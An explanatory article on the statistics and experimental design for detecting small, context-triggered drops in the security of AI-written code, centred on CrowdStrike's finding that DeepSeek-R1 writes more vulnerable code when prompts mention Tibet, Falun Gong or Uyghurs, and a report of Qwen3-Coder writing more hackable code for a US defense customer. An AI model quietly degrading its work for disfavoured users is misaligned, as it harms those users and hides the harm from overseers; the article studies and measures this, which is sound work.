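# Measuring small shifts in AI code quality when the baseline is poor and the scorer makes errors

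## Why small changes in code quality are hard to measure

Large language models write a growing share of the world's software, and what they write depends on how people prompt them. Most of that dependence is harmless or useful, but it would be troubling if a model wrote worse code when the prompt mentioned a group, place or purpose irrelevant to the programming task. In 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported this pattern in the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. A fall in output quality that appears only when the prompt contains a particular feature is called conditional degradation.

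Suppose a model writes flawed code 20% of the time on ordinary prompts and 24% of the time when the prompt names a certain group. To find out whether the difference is real and how large it is, a researcher gives the model the same tasks under two conditions, a test condition that names the group and a baseline that does not. A scorer then labels each program as flawed or sound, and the researcher uses statistics to distinguish a shift in the model from chance variation in the sample. This is difficult because scorers make mistakes, and because a shift of the same size is harder to distinguish from chance when the baseline code is already poor.

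### How static analyzers and AI judges label code

A static analyzer is a program that searches source code for patterns of insecure code without running it. Bandit, an analyzer for Python, parses the code into a syntax tree (an outline of its statements and expressions) and runs a set of small checks over the tree, as Lunghi, Djire and colleagues explain in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026). The check called Bandit's *B608* covers SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text. It flags any string that looks like a database query and that the program builds by joining pieces together. The first of these two functions sets it off:

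```python
def find_user(db, name):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

def get_invoice(db, user, invoice_id):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ?", (invoice_id,))
```

A visitor who enters `' OR '1'='1` as a name changes the first query so that it returns every user. B608 flags the line only because the code matches a pattern. Pattern rules like this produce false alarms because they would also flag the line if `name` were a fixed value that no attacker could change.

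Data-flow tracing reduces such alarms by checking where the inserted text came from. In the taint rules of Semgrep, an analyzer for many languages, the rule's author lists sources (places where untrusted data enters), sinks (functions where that data could do damage) and sanitizers (functions that make it safe). Semgrep marks data from a source as tainted, follows it through assignments and calls, and raises an alert if it reaches a sink without passing a sanitizer. The basic version follows data only within a single function, while Semgrep Pro can also follow it from one function into another. The basic version can therefore miss the same flaw when a program reads the name in one function and builds the query in another.

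CodeQL, GitHub's analyzer, stores the code in a database and builds a graph of how values move through it, within one function or across the whole program. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* gives the example `y = x + 1`. Ordinary data-flow analysis does not follow `x` into `y`, because `y` holds a different value, but taint tracking does, because `y` derives from `x`. The graph is incomplete because CodeQL cannot compute the flow through library functions whose source code is unavailable, the targets of some calls are known only at run time, and two variables can point to the same memory.

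None of this helps with `get_invoice`. The function passes the invoice number to the database safely, so there is no injection to find. But it never compares `user` with the invoice's owner, so any customer can read another customer's invoices by changing the number. *SPLASH* (2026), a paper on locating security flaws in generated code, makes the general point that analyzers are good at flagging dangerous code that is present, but a missing check often leaves them no pattern to match.

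An AI judge is a language model that receives the program, often with the task description and a definition of "secure", and returns a verdict. Lunghi and colleagues had their judge count a program as secure if it contained no vulnerability that someone could exploit in the context of the task. Such a judge can in principle notice the missing ownership check, but it may give different verdicts on the same code, whereas an analyzer with fixed rules gives the same result each time. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, warn that AI judges can hallucinate. They also caution that human review is laborious and needs its own reliability checks, and that every static tool has its own bias.

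Some studies combine static analysis with model judges. *RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first scans each program with CodeQL and counts it as secure if no alert appears. If there is an alert, several "voter" models assess it and a final judge model decides whether it is a false alarm. This removes many false alarms (fewer than half of the 89 raw alerts that the team reviewed were real), but it can't catch flaws that CodeQL misses, such as the one in `get_invoice`, because those programs never reach the judge. Other researchers attack the running program with a prepared exploit instead of labelling the code by reading it. This gives firmer evidence about the flaw that the exploit targets, but none about other flaws.

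### The arithmetic of a small shift

Leave scorer mistakes aside for a moment. A researcher collects 500 programs under each condition and gets these (invented) counts:

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test condition | 120 | 380 | 500 |
| Baseline | 100 | 400 | 500 |

The risk difference is the flaw rate in the test condition minus the rate in the baseline, or 24% − 20% = 4 percentage points. The risk ratio is the first rate divided by the second, or 24 / 20 = 1.20. The odds ratio divides the odds instead, where odds are the number of flawed programs per sound one, giving (120/380) / (100/400) = 1.26. All three describe the same data, so "four points more" and "20% more" are both accurate. The odds ratio is common in published work because logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, produces it. Readers tend to mistake it for a risk ratio, which exaggerates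 the effect when flaws are common.

A second run of the experiment would give somewhat different counts. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies between such repetitions. For a risk difference between rates p₁ and p₀, from n₁ and n₀ programs, it is

√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ ],

which comes to 2.6 points here. The formula treats the 500 programs in each condition as independent. Ten answers to one task resemble each other and carry less information than answers to ten different tasks.

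A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from −1.1 to 9.1 points. Intervals built this way contain the true difference in 95% of repeated experiments. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the two conditions had the same flaw rate. Here it is about 0.13, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference is therefore not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that there is no difference, because the interval also includes a difference of nine points.

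Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size. If the true rates are 20% and 24%, an experiment with 500 programs per condition has a power of about 33%, so about two out of three experiments would miss the effect. With 2,000 independent programs per condition, the standard error halves and power rises to about 86%.

Scorer errors can make the flag rate differ from the true flaw rate. The true flaw rate is the share of outputs that are flawed by a reference standard, such as expert review or a working exploit. The flag rate is the share that the scorer marks as flawed. If the scorer flags 70 of the 100 flawed baseline programs and 60 of the 400 sound ones, its sensitivity (the share of flawed outputs it flags) is 70%, and its specificity (the share of sound outputs it leaves unflagged) is 340/400, or 85%. The flag rate is then 130/500, or 26%, although the true flaw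 rate is 20%, and nearly half of the flags (60 of the 130) are false.

Youden's J summarizes such a scorer's performance as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0.55 here. This equals the rate at which the scorer flags flawed code (70%) minus the rate at which it flags sound code (15%). A perfect scorer has a J of 1, and one that flags programs at random has a J of 0, whatever its flag rate.

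### How flawed ordinary AI code is now

The same four-point shift is much easier to detect in good code than in poor code. With 500 programs per condition and perfect labels:

| Baseline → test | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Standard error (points) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% → 6% | 3.00 | 3.13 | 1.2 | 90% |
| 20% → 24% | 1.20 | 1.26 | 2.6 | 33% |
| 50% → 54% | 1.08 | 1.17 | 3.2 | 24% |
| 70% → 74% | 1.06 | 1.22 | 2.8 | 29% |

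Small changes are easier to detect when flawed code is rare, because the standard error depends on p(1 − p), where p is the share of code that is flawed. This term is small when p is near zero and largest at 50%. If a model almost never wrote flawed code, a small increase in flaws would be detectable with relatively few samples. Current models write flawed code much more often, so detecting the same increase takes more samples.

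Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 600 programming tasks in Python, Java and C, then ran static analyzers on its answers and on human-written code for the same tasks. Semgrep reported security findings in 30.2% of the model's answers and 22.7% of the human ones. Other analyzers found ordinary defects in about two thirds of the model's answers, close to the human rate. The tasks are deliberately hard, because the team kept only those on which at least two older models had each produced three or more findings. In the full collection from which the tasks were selected, Semgrep flagged about 8% of the Python functions written by an older OpenAI model and 5.6% of the human ones.

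Newer models also often write insecure code. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* covers 11 new models on 80 tasks, with prompts that did not mention security. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the security tests, and six scored between 50% and 53%. Veracode sells tools for finding security flaws, so it benefits from bad results, but academic groups report similar or worse figures. Pass rates varied widely by programming language, from 63% in Python to 30% in Java, according to the company's July announcement, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026).

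The two largest recent academic tests both run the generated program against an attack. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) drew 100 answers from each of 32 models on 119 short tasks. Among the newest flagship models, the share of answers that worked but failed the security test ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) built 450 much larger tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities and gave them to six coding agents, which can build and test their own code. The agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best, Claude Fable 5, produced working code that was also secure for only 25.1%.

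Both tests included GPT-5.6 Sol. In the second, its code worked on 89.1% of tasks but was both working and secure on only 24.7%. Its code was therefore working but insecure on 64% of tasks, compared with 13% in the first test. The two groups ran the model differently, but most of that gap probably comes from the tasks. A flaw rate depends on both the model and the tasks, so a researcher cannot take a baseline from someone else's benchmark.

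A baseline measured with one scorer can't be assumed to hold for another. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 build 400 web applications and collected 6,721 findings from a set of scanners, about 17 per application. Static tools produced 7.3 findings per application in Node.js and 0.6 in PHP. This difference is weak evidence about the quality of the PHP code, because one of the two static analyzers used on it raised only four findings across 60 applications, and no tool checked the PHP packages for known vulnerabilities. Andročec treats the absolute count as uninterpretable and relies on comparisons, arguing that a fixed set of scanners holds the bias constant between prompts. This holds only if the scanners err at the same rates under both prompts.

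High flaw rates also make declines hard to detect, because code cannot get much worse on a task the model already fails. All six agents in Wu and colleagues' test failed to secure the same 252 of the 450 tasks. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that log injection, a flaw that lets an attacker forge entries in a program's log, stayed near the maximum rate in every model family they tested. If 56% of the tasks in an experiment cannot get worse, the rest must worsen by about nine points to shift the average by four. Some of those 252 tasks may have a little room to decline, since each agent had a single attempt, but a benchmark built to be hard for current models is poorly suited to detecting a small deterioration.

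Large effects of context are still easy to see without careful statistics. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers that were both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. The shifts at issue in conditional degradation may be a fifth the size of that 21.5-point increase.

### How a measured shift can mislead

At least five things can create or distort a gap between two conditions without a matching change in how harmful the code is. Chance alone gives a gap of four points or more, in either direction, in about one of every eight experiments like the invented one above. Selecting among many tests adds to this, because a researcher who tries 20 trigger words at the 0.05 threshold should expect one "significant" result even if none of the words has any effect. Scorer error can turn a change in style into an apparent shift, as when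 a trigger leads the model to split its code into more functions and an analyzer that works one function at a time loses track of the data. Missing outputs can make a model look better than it is. Improta and colleagues found the fewest flagged C functions in the code from Alibaba's Qwen, but 16% of Qwen's C answers were empty or malformed, and Semgrep cannot flag code that it fails to parse. Finally, the flag rate may not track harm. Lunghi and colleagues found this when they fed analyzer alerts back to three models as they wrote code. The share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but an independent judge confirmed a significant gain in working, secure programs in only two.

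## Experiments that change only the context of a coding request

A prompt-substitution experiment changes only the context of a coding task, so a difference in flaw rates too large to be chance must come from the context. Economists use the same method to study hiring when they send employers matching applications under different names. The method suits language models because a model that receives each request in a fresh session retains nothing from the previous one. Researchers can therefore run every task under every condition, whereas a patient in a clinical trial usually receives only one of the treatments.

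The hard part is changing only one thing. Adding "for a hospital in Tibet" to a prompt introduces an industry, a place and several extra words, and any of them might affect the code.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known result comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, such as database access, web development and cryptography. They put the context in the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's request. The basic prompt was "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", to which they added a type of organization, a geopolitical phrase or both. One version ended "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan".

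CrowdStrike lists 25 options for the organization and nine for the geopolitical phrase, including "none" in each list. These allow 225 combinations, but the researchers tested 121. That number would result if 13 named organizations appeared only without a geopolitical phrase and the other 12 options appeared with all nine phrase options (12 × 9 + 13 = 121). With 50 tasks, the 121 configurations gave 6,050 different prompts. The researchers sent each prompt five times to each model, for a total of 30,250 requests per model.

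CrowdStrike ran the full DeepSeek-R1 from its published weights, so that filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the answers. It also tested a smaller DeepSeek model and several models from other companies. An AI judge scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable), and a human annotator scored 85 answers as a check. CrowdStrike does not state which scores counted as vulnerable.

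With no added context, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike calls "almost 50%". The company also reports significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, or the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. It gives no flaw rates for those prompts, and the strength of its significance claims depends on how it accounted for testing 121 configurations. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of the requests that mentioned Falun Gong.

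CrowdStrike gives two examples. In the first, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a secure program for PayPal transactions when the prompt had no added context. When the prompt also mentioned a financial institution based in Tibet, the model hard-coded secret values, read user data insecurely and produced invalid PHP. In the second, a prompt with several triggers requested a complete web application. The application worked, but anyone could open every page, including the administrator's panel. Repeated attempts all had severe flaws, and 35% protected passwords badly or not at all. A request for a football fan club's website produced less severe flaws, but CrowdStrike gives no count for it. These examples show how bad the code can be but can't show how often a trigger makes it worse.

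CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish a cause. It suggests that DeepSeek may have trained its models to follow Chinese rules that require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and that this training may have taught them to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with negative traits. CrowdStrike compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model in one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in unrelated tasks. It thinks DeepSeek probably did not deliberately train the model to write insecure code. It also cautions that the triggers make insecure code more common on average but do not produce it every time, and that other models may have their own triggers.

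Results from the other models could test this explanation. CrowdStrike sent the same prompts to Western models but reports only their flaw rates without triggers. If their code also got worse when the prompt mentioned Tibet, Chinese political training could not be the whole explanation. The smaller DeepSeek model, which DeepSeek made by training one of Meta's Llama models on R1's answers, could provide another test. CrowdStrike found similar or stronger biases in it. If the original Llama model lacked them, training on R1's answers probably passed them on.

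### Choosing the comparison

The 8.2-point increase is the difference between the results for a prompt about an industrial control system in Tibet and those for a prompt with no context. Industrial control systems run equipment such as pumps and power lines, and a model might write different code for them wherever they are. Some of the increase may therefore be unrelated to Tibet.

Earlier figures support this. *The Washington Post* reported CrowdStrike's first results in September 2025, two months before the company published its own account. The passage in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* describes nearly identical requests in English that named different regions and purposes. Press reports of the September release give a flaw rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems with no place named. Combining this figure with the two from November splits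 the increase almost in half:

| Comparison | Flaw rates | Difference (points) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control system in Tibet vs no context | 27.2% vs 19% | 8.2 | 1.43 |
| Control system, no place vs no context | 22.8% vs 19% | 3.8 | 1.20 |
| Control system in Tibet vs control system, no place | 27.2% vs 22.8% | 4.4 | 1.19 |

On these figures, mentioning Tibet adds 4.4 points. Each configuration produced 250 answers (50 tasks, each run five times). Even if all 250 were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −3 to 12 points, so the data are compatible with the mention having no effect.

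The calculation combines two reports of what appears to be one experiment, and it is invalid if CrowdStrike changed its scoring or its set of answers between them. Both 27.2% (68 answers) and 22.8% (57 answers) are multiples of 0.4%, as any rate based on 250 answers must be, which is weak evidence that neither changed. The press reports are less clear about what the September figure covers. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* gives a rate of about 23% for "standard" responses. If that means all requests without a political trigger, it conflicts with the 19% in the November report. CrowdStrike could resolve this by publishing the rates for all 121 configurations.

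Tom's Hardware reports the highest rate in the press coverage, 42.1%, for requests on behalf of the Islamic State, and says the model refused 61% of such requests. Governments around the world treat the Islamic State as a terrorist organization, so a model could learn to associate it with harm without any training in Chinese politics. The result fits CrowdStrike's idea that negative associations spill over into code, but it does little to show where those associations came from.

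The right baseline depends on the question. An engineer in Tibet who wants to know how a full description of the project affects the code can use the 8.2-point figure. Testing whether the model treats Tibet differently requires a baseline with the same kind of system in another place. Even the 22.8% baseline is imperfect for this because it includes no location, and adding any location might change the code. CrowdStrike's list includes "based in the USA", so its data probably contain a closer comparison.

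### Attempts to repeat the result

No independent group appears to have published a replication of CrowdStrike's experiment on DeepSeek-R1. The closest test is by Booz Allen (2026), an American consulting firm that works mainly for the US government. It ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The system prompt in its technical appendix is almost the same as CrowdStrike's, with 27 triggers that combine a type of organization with a place or customer. The user's task stays the same, which avoids one common source of bias.

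Booz Allen's study is still a test of a related claim rather than a replication, because it used DeepSeek V4-Pro instead of R1 and many of its triggers concern American government work. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that the trials also covered reviewing and modifying code, with the user posing as a developer for an American, Chinese or Russian organization. The firm wrote its triggers in two languages, for 54 versions in total. If the 2,800 trials included all of them, each model received each version only about ten times, too few to detect a small shift.

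*Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US* (Arghire, October 2026) reported a similar pattern in Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. The model's code was 19% more likely to be hackable when the customer was an American defense contractor than when it was a Chinese organization. From a flaw rate of 20%, that would be a rise of just 3.8 percentage points. Without a third condition that names neither country, the comparison also can't show whether the American customer received worse code than usual or the Chinese one received better code.

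### When the context also changes the task

*SECDRIFT* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested whether models write different code for critical infrastructure such as hospitals, banks and nuclear plants. Its 5,355 evaluations covered nine Python tasks, eight sectors and seven models, with five repeats. One model returned nothing, so the analysis covered six. A program counted as vulnerable if Bandit or Semgrep raised any alert.

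The experiment had three main conditions, and the researchers later added a placebo, meaning an added context of the same form that they expected to have no effect of its own:

| Condition | Prompt | Programs | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Generic task with a list of parameters and an example | 235 | 14.0% |
| Vocabulary only | The same prompt with words from the sector | 1,958 | 13.2% |
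| Industry | A new request written for the sector | 1,959 | 11.4% |
| Placebo | A new request written for online shopping or education | 486 | 10.5% |

Code for critical infrastructure looked slightly safer, by 2.7 points before rounding, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.24). The industry prompts also differed from the baseline in more than the industry. All nine left out the example and the explicit list of parameters. Six changed the inputs or the way other code would call the function, and three changed the task itself. For example, one baseline task is to write a function that fetches a web address, while its industry version is to write one that retrieves financial settlements by date.

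These changes matter because almost all of the apparent improvement came from two tasks. In one, the baseline prompt asked for a function to load saved data in a single format. The industry version asked for several formats, and the flag rate fell from 100% to 88.3%. The other task asked for a function to read files. Its industry version used a fixed folder and dropped a parameter, and the flag rate fell from 16% to 1.4%. All the alerts on this task came from a Bandit rule that flags hard-coded temporary folders, so the choice of folder in the prompt alone could have affected the count. Without these two tasks, the flag rates were 2.2% for the baseline prompts and 2.5% for the industry prompts.

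The vocabulary-only condition gives a cleaner comparison. Its prompts kept the parameters and the example, but replaced words such as "database" and "users" with terms from the sector. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran call this version a "matched baseline", although it is the test condition and the generic prompt is its baseline. The flag rate differed by 0.8 points between the two (p = 0.76). However, with only 235 programs in the baseline, the experiment could easily have missed a shift of four points. The prompts also differed in length, averaging 542 characters with the sector's vocabulary and 463 without.

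The placebo prompts, which asked for online shopping and education code, tested whether models take special care with critical infrastructure. If they did, the placebo code should have been flagged about as often as the baseline code. Its flag rate was instead close to that of the industry prompts (10.5% against 11.4%, p = 0.63), so critical infrastructure probably had no special effect. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran attribute any gap to the extra operational detail that all industry prompts contain. But the placebo prompts also left out the parameters and the example, so those omissions could explain the gap equally well. Separating the two explanations would require prompts that add the operational detail and keep everything else.

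None of the eight sectors differed significantly from the baseline, and their rates ranged from 9.4% to 13.5%. This result doesn't contradict CrowdStrike's, because the contexts contained no politically sensitive groups or places, and DeepSeek-R1, one of the six models, produced code for only 43% of the prompts.

### Describing the programmer instead of the project

In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and changed the description of the person asking for help. They used 18 personas, which combined three nationalities (Brazilian, Indian and Spanish), three genders and two levels of experience, plus a neutral prompt with no persona. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B each attempted 1,055 programming puzzles once under every condition. The team tried five ways of presenting the persona and chose the one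 that showed most clearly in the answers, which made an effect most likely to appear.

The study found no systematic pattern in security across the personas. Bandit raised 40 alerts across Gemini's 20,045 programs, too few to compare the personas. It raised 916 for GPT-OSS, with 34 to 71 per persona. The neutral prompt had 48 alerts, the same as the average persona. But the tasks were programming puzzles, which rarely involve passwords, databases or web pages and so give a model few chances to write insecure code. The result is weak evidence about the kinds of task CrowdStrike used.

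The results for correctness show why such an experiment needs a placebo. With the neutral prompt, Gemini solved 67.6% of the puzzles and GPT-OSS solved 36.7%. Gemini scored lower with all 18 personas, by 1.5 points on average, while GPT-OSS scored higher with all 18, by 4.5 points on average. Since each model's score moved in the same direction whatever the persona, the specific nationality or gender is unlikely to be the main cause. A placebo description, such as one that mentions the programmer's favorite sport, would have tested whether any description of the programmer has the same effect.

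Two features of the neutral condition could also have shifted all 18 comparisons at once. The team ran the neutral prompt only once per puzzle, so a lucky run would make every persona look worse, which could explain part of Gemini's small decline. With GPT-OSS, 275 neutral answers never finished, compared with about 200 for the average persona. The published accuracy figures are consistent with counting unfinished answers as failures, so some of the personas' apparent gain may come from finishing more often rather than from better code.

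The personas did change how Gemini wrote. Many answers included greetings or text in the person's native language, and the code scored 2 to 10 points lower on a maintainability index. Gupta and colleagues caution that the extra text may itself have lowered the scores. Some of the change may also be appropriate, because experience, unlike nationality or gender, is relevant to the task, and a beginner can benefit from longer code with more explanation.

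### How far wording alone can move the flaw rate

A shift of four points means less because harmless changes in wording also have an effect. In *The Language of Security*, Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) took 150 task descriptions and made thousands of variants, each with one phrase missing. They gave both sets to three open models and scanned the code with CodeQL. With the variants, the share of flagged Python programs rose from 38.0% to 45.2% for Microsoft's Phi-4, from 40.7% to 45.5% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and from 37.3% to 39.1% for Athene.

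Deleting a phrase therefore went with an increase of about two to seven points. Some phrases carried real requirements, so not all of these deletions were harmless. The mix of tasks may also explain part of the increase, because long descriptions contain more phrases to delete and so make up a larger share of the variants than of the originals. Comparing each variant with its own original would remove this problem. The same comparison would help in any experiment on context, because a change in the mix of tasks can shift the average even if no individual task's result changes.

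Much larger effects are easier to recognize. In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) wrote 165 Python tasks at four levels of clarity, ranging from precise requirements to a general goal with missing details and sometimes contradictions. They kept the prompts similar in length and left out any advice on security. Ten models wrote the code, and the flaw rates cover only programs that did what the prompt asked.

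The rate of flaws in handling errors and other exceptional conditions rose from 23% with the clearest prompts to 59% with the vaguest. The rate of access-control flaws, which let people reach things they shouldn't, rose from 14% to 50%. Other types hardly changed. Calculation errors stayed between 4% and 5%, and flaws such as SQL injection stayed near 31%.

To check that these results did not depend on particular words, Wang and colleagues wrote two more versions of every prompt at the same level of clarity. The three versions never differed by more than six points for any type of flaw. An increase of 35 points clearly exceeds that variation, so small imperfections in the design could not have produced it, but an increase of 4.4 points falls within it. The clarity experiment isn't an example of conditional degradation, since a vague prompt leaves out information that the model needs, but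 it shows how large an effect must be to exceed the variation caused by wording.

### Designing a cleaner comparison

A researcher who suspects that a model writes worse code for Tibet could add these phrases to otherwise identical prompts:

| Condition | Added phrase |
|---|---|
| No context | None |
| Matched baseline | for an industrial control system based in Nepal |
| Placebo | for an industrial control system based in Bolivia |
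| Test | for an industrial control system based in Tibet |

The matched baseline keeps the task, type of system and prompt length the same and changes only the place. The difference in results between the Tibet and Nepal prompts then estimates the effect of naming one place instead of the other. Comparing with the no-context prompt is still useful for measuring the effect of the whole phrase, but it can't isolate the effect of naming Tibet.

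The placebo shows how much the flaw rate varies between places that should make no difference. If Bolivia and Nepal differ by four points, a four-point gap between Tibet and Nepal is unremarkable. One placebo gives only a rough idea of this variation, so using many is better. Suppose a researcher tests Tibet and 19 ordinary places, and Tibet has the highest flaw rate. If all 20 places had equal effects, this would happen by chance one time in 20, giving a p-value of 0.05. The calculation needs no assumption about how similar the answers to one task are, because the researcher uses the same tasks for every place.

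A clear result for Tibet could have a cause other than political sensitivity. Tibet is also remote and thinly populated, and it probably appears less often than most countries in writing about software. To test political sensitivity, the researcher needs several sensitive places and several non-sensitive places that resemble them in those respects. Each context should also appear in a few different wordings, since an effect that disappears when "based in" becomes "located in" probably comes from the wording.

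The prompts should all ask for the same function, with the same inputs, outputs and any examples. The researcher can check this automatically by removing the added phrase from every prompt and confirming that the remaining text is identical. Length is easiest to control in advance. When Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran adjusted for it afterwards, the industry prompts went from looking slightly safer to looking slightly riskier, though neither result was significant. Length varied with the task in their data, so the adjustment could not separate the effect of length from the effect of the task.

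Every task appears in every condition, so tasks don't need to be assigned at random the way patients are in most clinical trials. Randomizing the order of the requests is still useful because it spreads changes in the online service across the conditions. If all the baseline requests run on Monday and all the Tibet requests on Tuesday, an overnight change in the service will look like an effect of Tibet. It also makes sense to randomize the order of scoring if the scorer is an AI judge that its provider may update.

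Running published weights on one's own computers, as CrowdStrike did with DeepSeek-R1, prevents unannounced changes to the model. With an online service, the researcher should request a specific dated version and record all the settings, because results from the same model can differ greatly between setups. All 765 requests that Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran sent to GPT-OSS-120B came back empty, while Gupta and colleagues obtained more than 16,000 usable answers from the same model through another service. The first team limited answers to 2,048 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and a model that reasons at length can use all of them before it starts on the code. The second team began with a limit of 16,384 and raised it for answers that failed to finish. If one condition needs more of these retries than another, the token limits also differ between conditions.

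The researcher should hide from the scorer which condition produced each program. This is harder when the context leaves traces in the output, as it did in Gemini's answers to the personas. An AI judge might rate the same code more harshly if "Tibet" appears in a comment or a variable name. The researcher can replace such names with neutral ones before scoring. The researcher can also insert "Tibet" into baseline programs, without changing what they do, and check whether the judge's scores change.

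## Deciding what to estimate when outputs are flawed or missing

Even with perfectly matched prompts, the result of an experiment depends on what the researcher counts. If a model refuses half of the requests that mention Tibet, the researcher can count those refusals as failures, count them as harmless or leave them out. The same data can then show a rise in flaws, a fall or no change. Clinical researchers face this problem when patients stop taking a drug or die before the final measurement. They solve it by defining an estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate, before the trial begins.

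The standard guidance is the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) from ICH, the international body through which drug regulators and companies agree on common rules. The addendum separates the estimand (the quantity to be estimated) from the estimator (the method of analysis) and the estimate (the resulting number). It tells researchers to settle them in that order, so that the available data or a favorite method doesn't determine the question.

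### The five parts of an estimand

An estimand has five parts. For the Tibet prompt, a researcher might fill them in like this:

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Population | Requests for small web and database programs in Python, represented by 200 tasks that count equally |
| Condition | "for an industrial control system based in Tibet", compared with the same phrase naming Nepal, on one fixed version of the model |
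| Outcome | Whether the model fails to deliver a program free of flaws that an expert can exploit |
| Intervening events | Count a refusal as a failure; rerun any answer that reaches the token limit, with a higher limit |
| Summary measure | Difference in failure rates, in percentage points, averaged over the tasks |

Changing any row can change the answer. CrowdStrike describes its conditions exactly, but it doesn't give a cutoff for the severity scores, so its outcome is unclear. It also doesn't state whether refusals stay in the denominator.

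ICH uses the term "intercurrent events" for events that happen after treatment starts and affect either the meaning of the measurement or whether it exists. A refusal is an intercurrent event, but a dropped connection causes ordinary missing data, because the answer would have been meaningful and the researcher failed to collect it. The remedy is to send the request again. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a study of AI judges, made a similar distinction by recording refusals separately from answers that its software could not read.

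ICH lists five strategies for intercurrent events, and each has a counterpart in code testing:

- A treatment policy strategy uses the final outcome whatever happened on the way. If the model refuses once and then answers a repeated request, the researcher scores the second answer. This can't work if no code ever arrives, just as it can't work for patients who die.
- A hypothetical strategy estimates the outcome in a world where the event did not happen. That is easy for an answer that ran out of tokens, because the researcher can raise the limit. It is much harder for a refusal.
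- A composite strategy makes the event part of the outcome, as the table does by counting a refusal as a failure.
- A while-on-treatment strategy uses whatever came before the event. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 often planned a program in detail, with snippets of code, before refusing to write it. A researcher could score those snippets, but they are fragments rather than programs.
- A principal stratum strategy limits the comparison to prompts that the model would answer under both conditions.

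### How a poor baseline changes the effect measure

The summary measure matters more when flaws are common. Suppose that a trigger adds five percentage points to the flaw rate at three different baselines:

| Baseline → test | Risk ratio for flawed code | Risk ratio for sound code | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% → 10% | 2.00 | 0.95 | 2.11 |
| 20% → 25% | 1.25 | 0.94 | 1.33 |
| 80% → 85% | 1.06 | 0.75 | 1.42 |

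Flawed code doubles at a baseline of 5% but rises by only 6% at a baseline of 80%, where the amount of sound code falls by a quarter. Both descriptions of the last row are accurate, so a researcher could choose between them to make the change sound more or less alarming. The odds ratio avoids this ambiguity, since counting sound programs instead of flawed ones only inverts it (1.42 becomes 1/1.42). But it ranks the three rows differently from both risk ratios, and few readers have an intuition for odds.

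The choice of measure also affects predictions for other tasks. CrowdStrike's 8.2-point increase for the control system in Tibet corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.59 and a risk ratio of 1.43. On tasks with a baseline of 80%, adding 8.2 points would give 88.2%, applying the odds ratio would give 86.4%, and applying the risk ratio would give an impossible 114%. On tasks with a baseline of 5%, the difference would give 13.2% and the odds ratio only 7.7%. Nothing in CrowdStrike's data shows which measure, if any, stays constant between tasks. The difference in points is usually the best main measure because it gives the number of extra flawed programs per 100 requests, but a report should always include both underlying rates.

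### Tasks that cannot get worse

A task with a flaw rate of 100% can only improve, as the task of loading saved data did in *SECDRIFT*, the test of critical-infrastructure prompts. The models usually chose Python's `pickle.load`, which can run code hidden in the file. The analyzers flagged all 25 baseline programs but only 88.3% of those written for the industry prompts. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran point out that this ceiling explains part of the fall. Chance could also explain much of it. Even if the 25 programs were independent, 25 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate as low as 86%.

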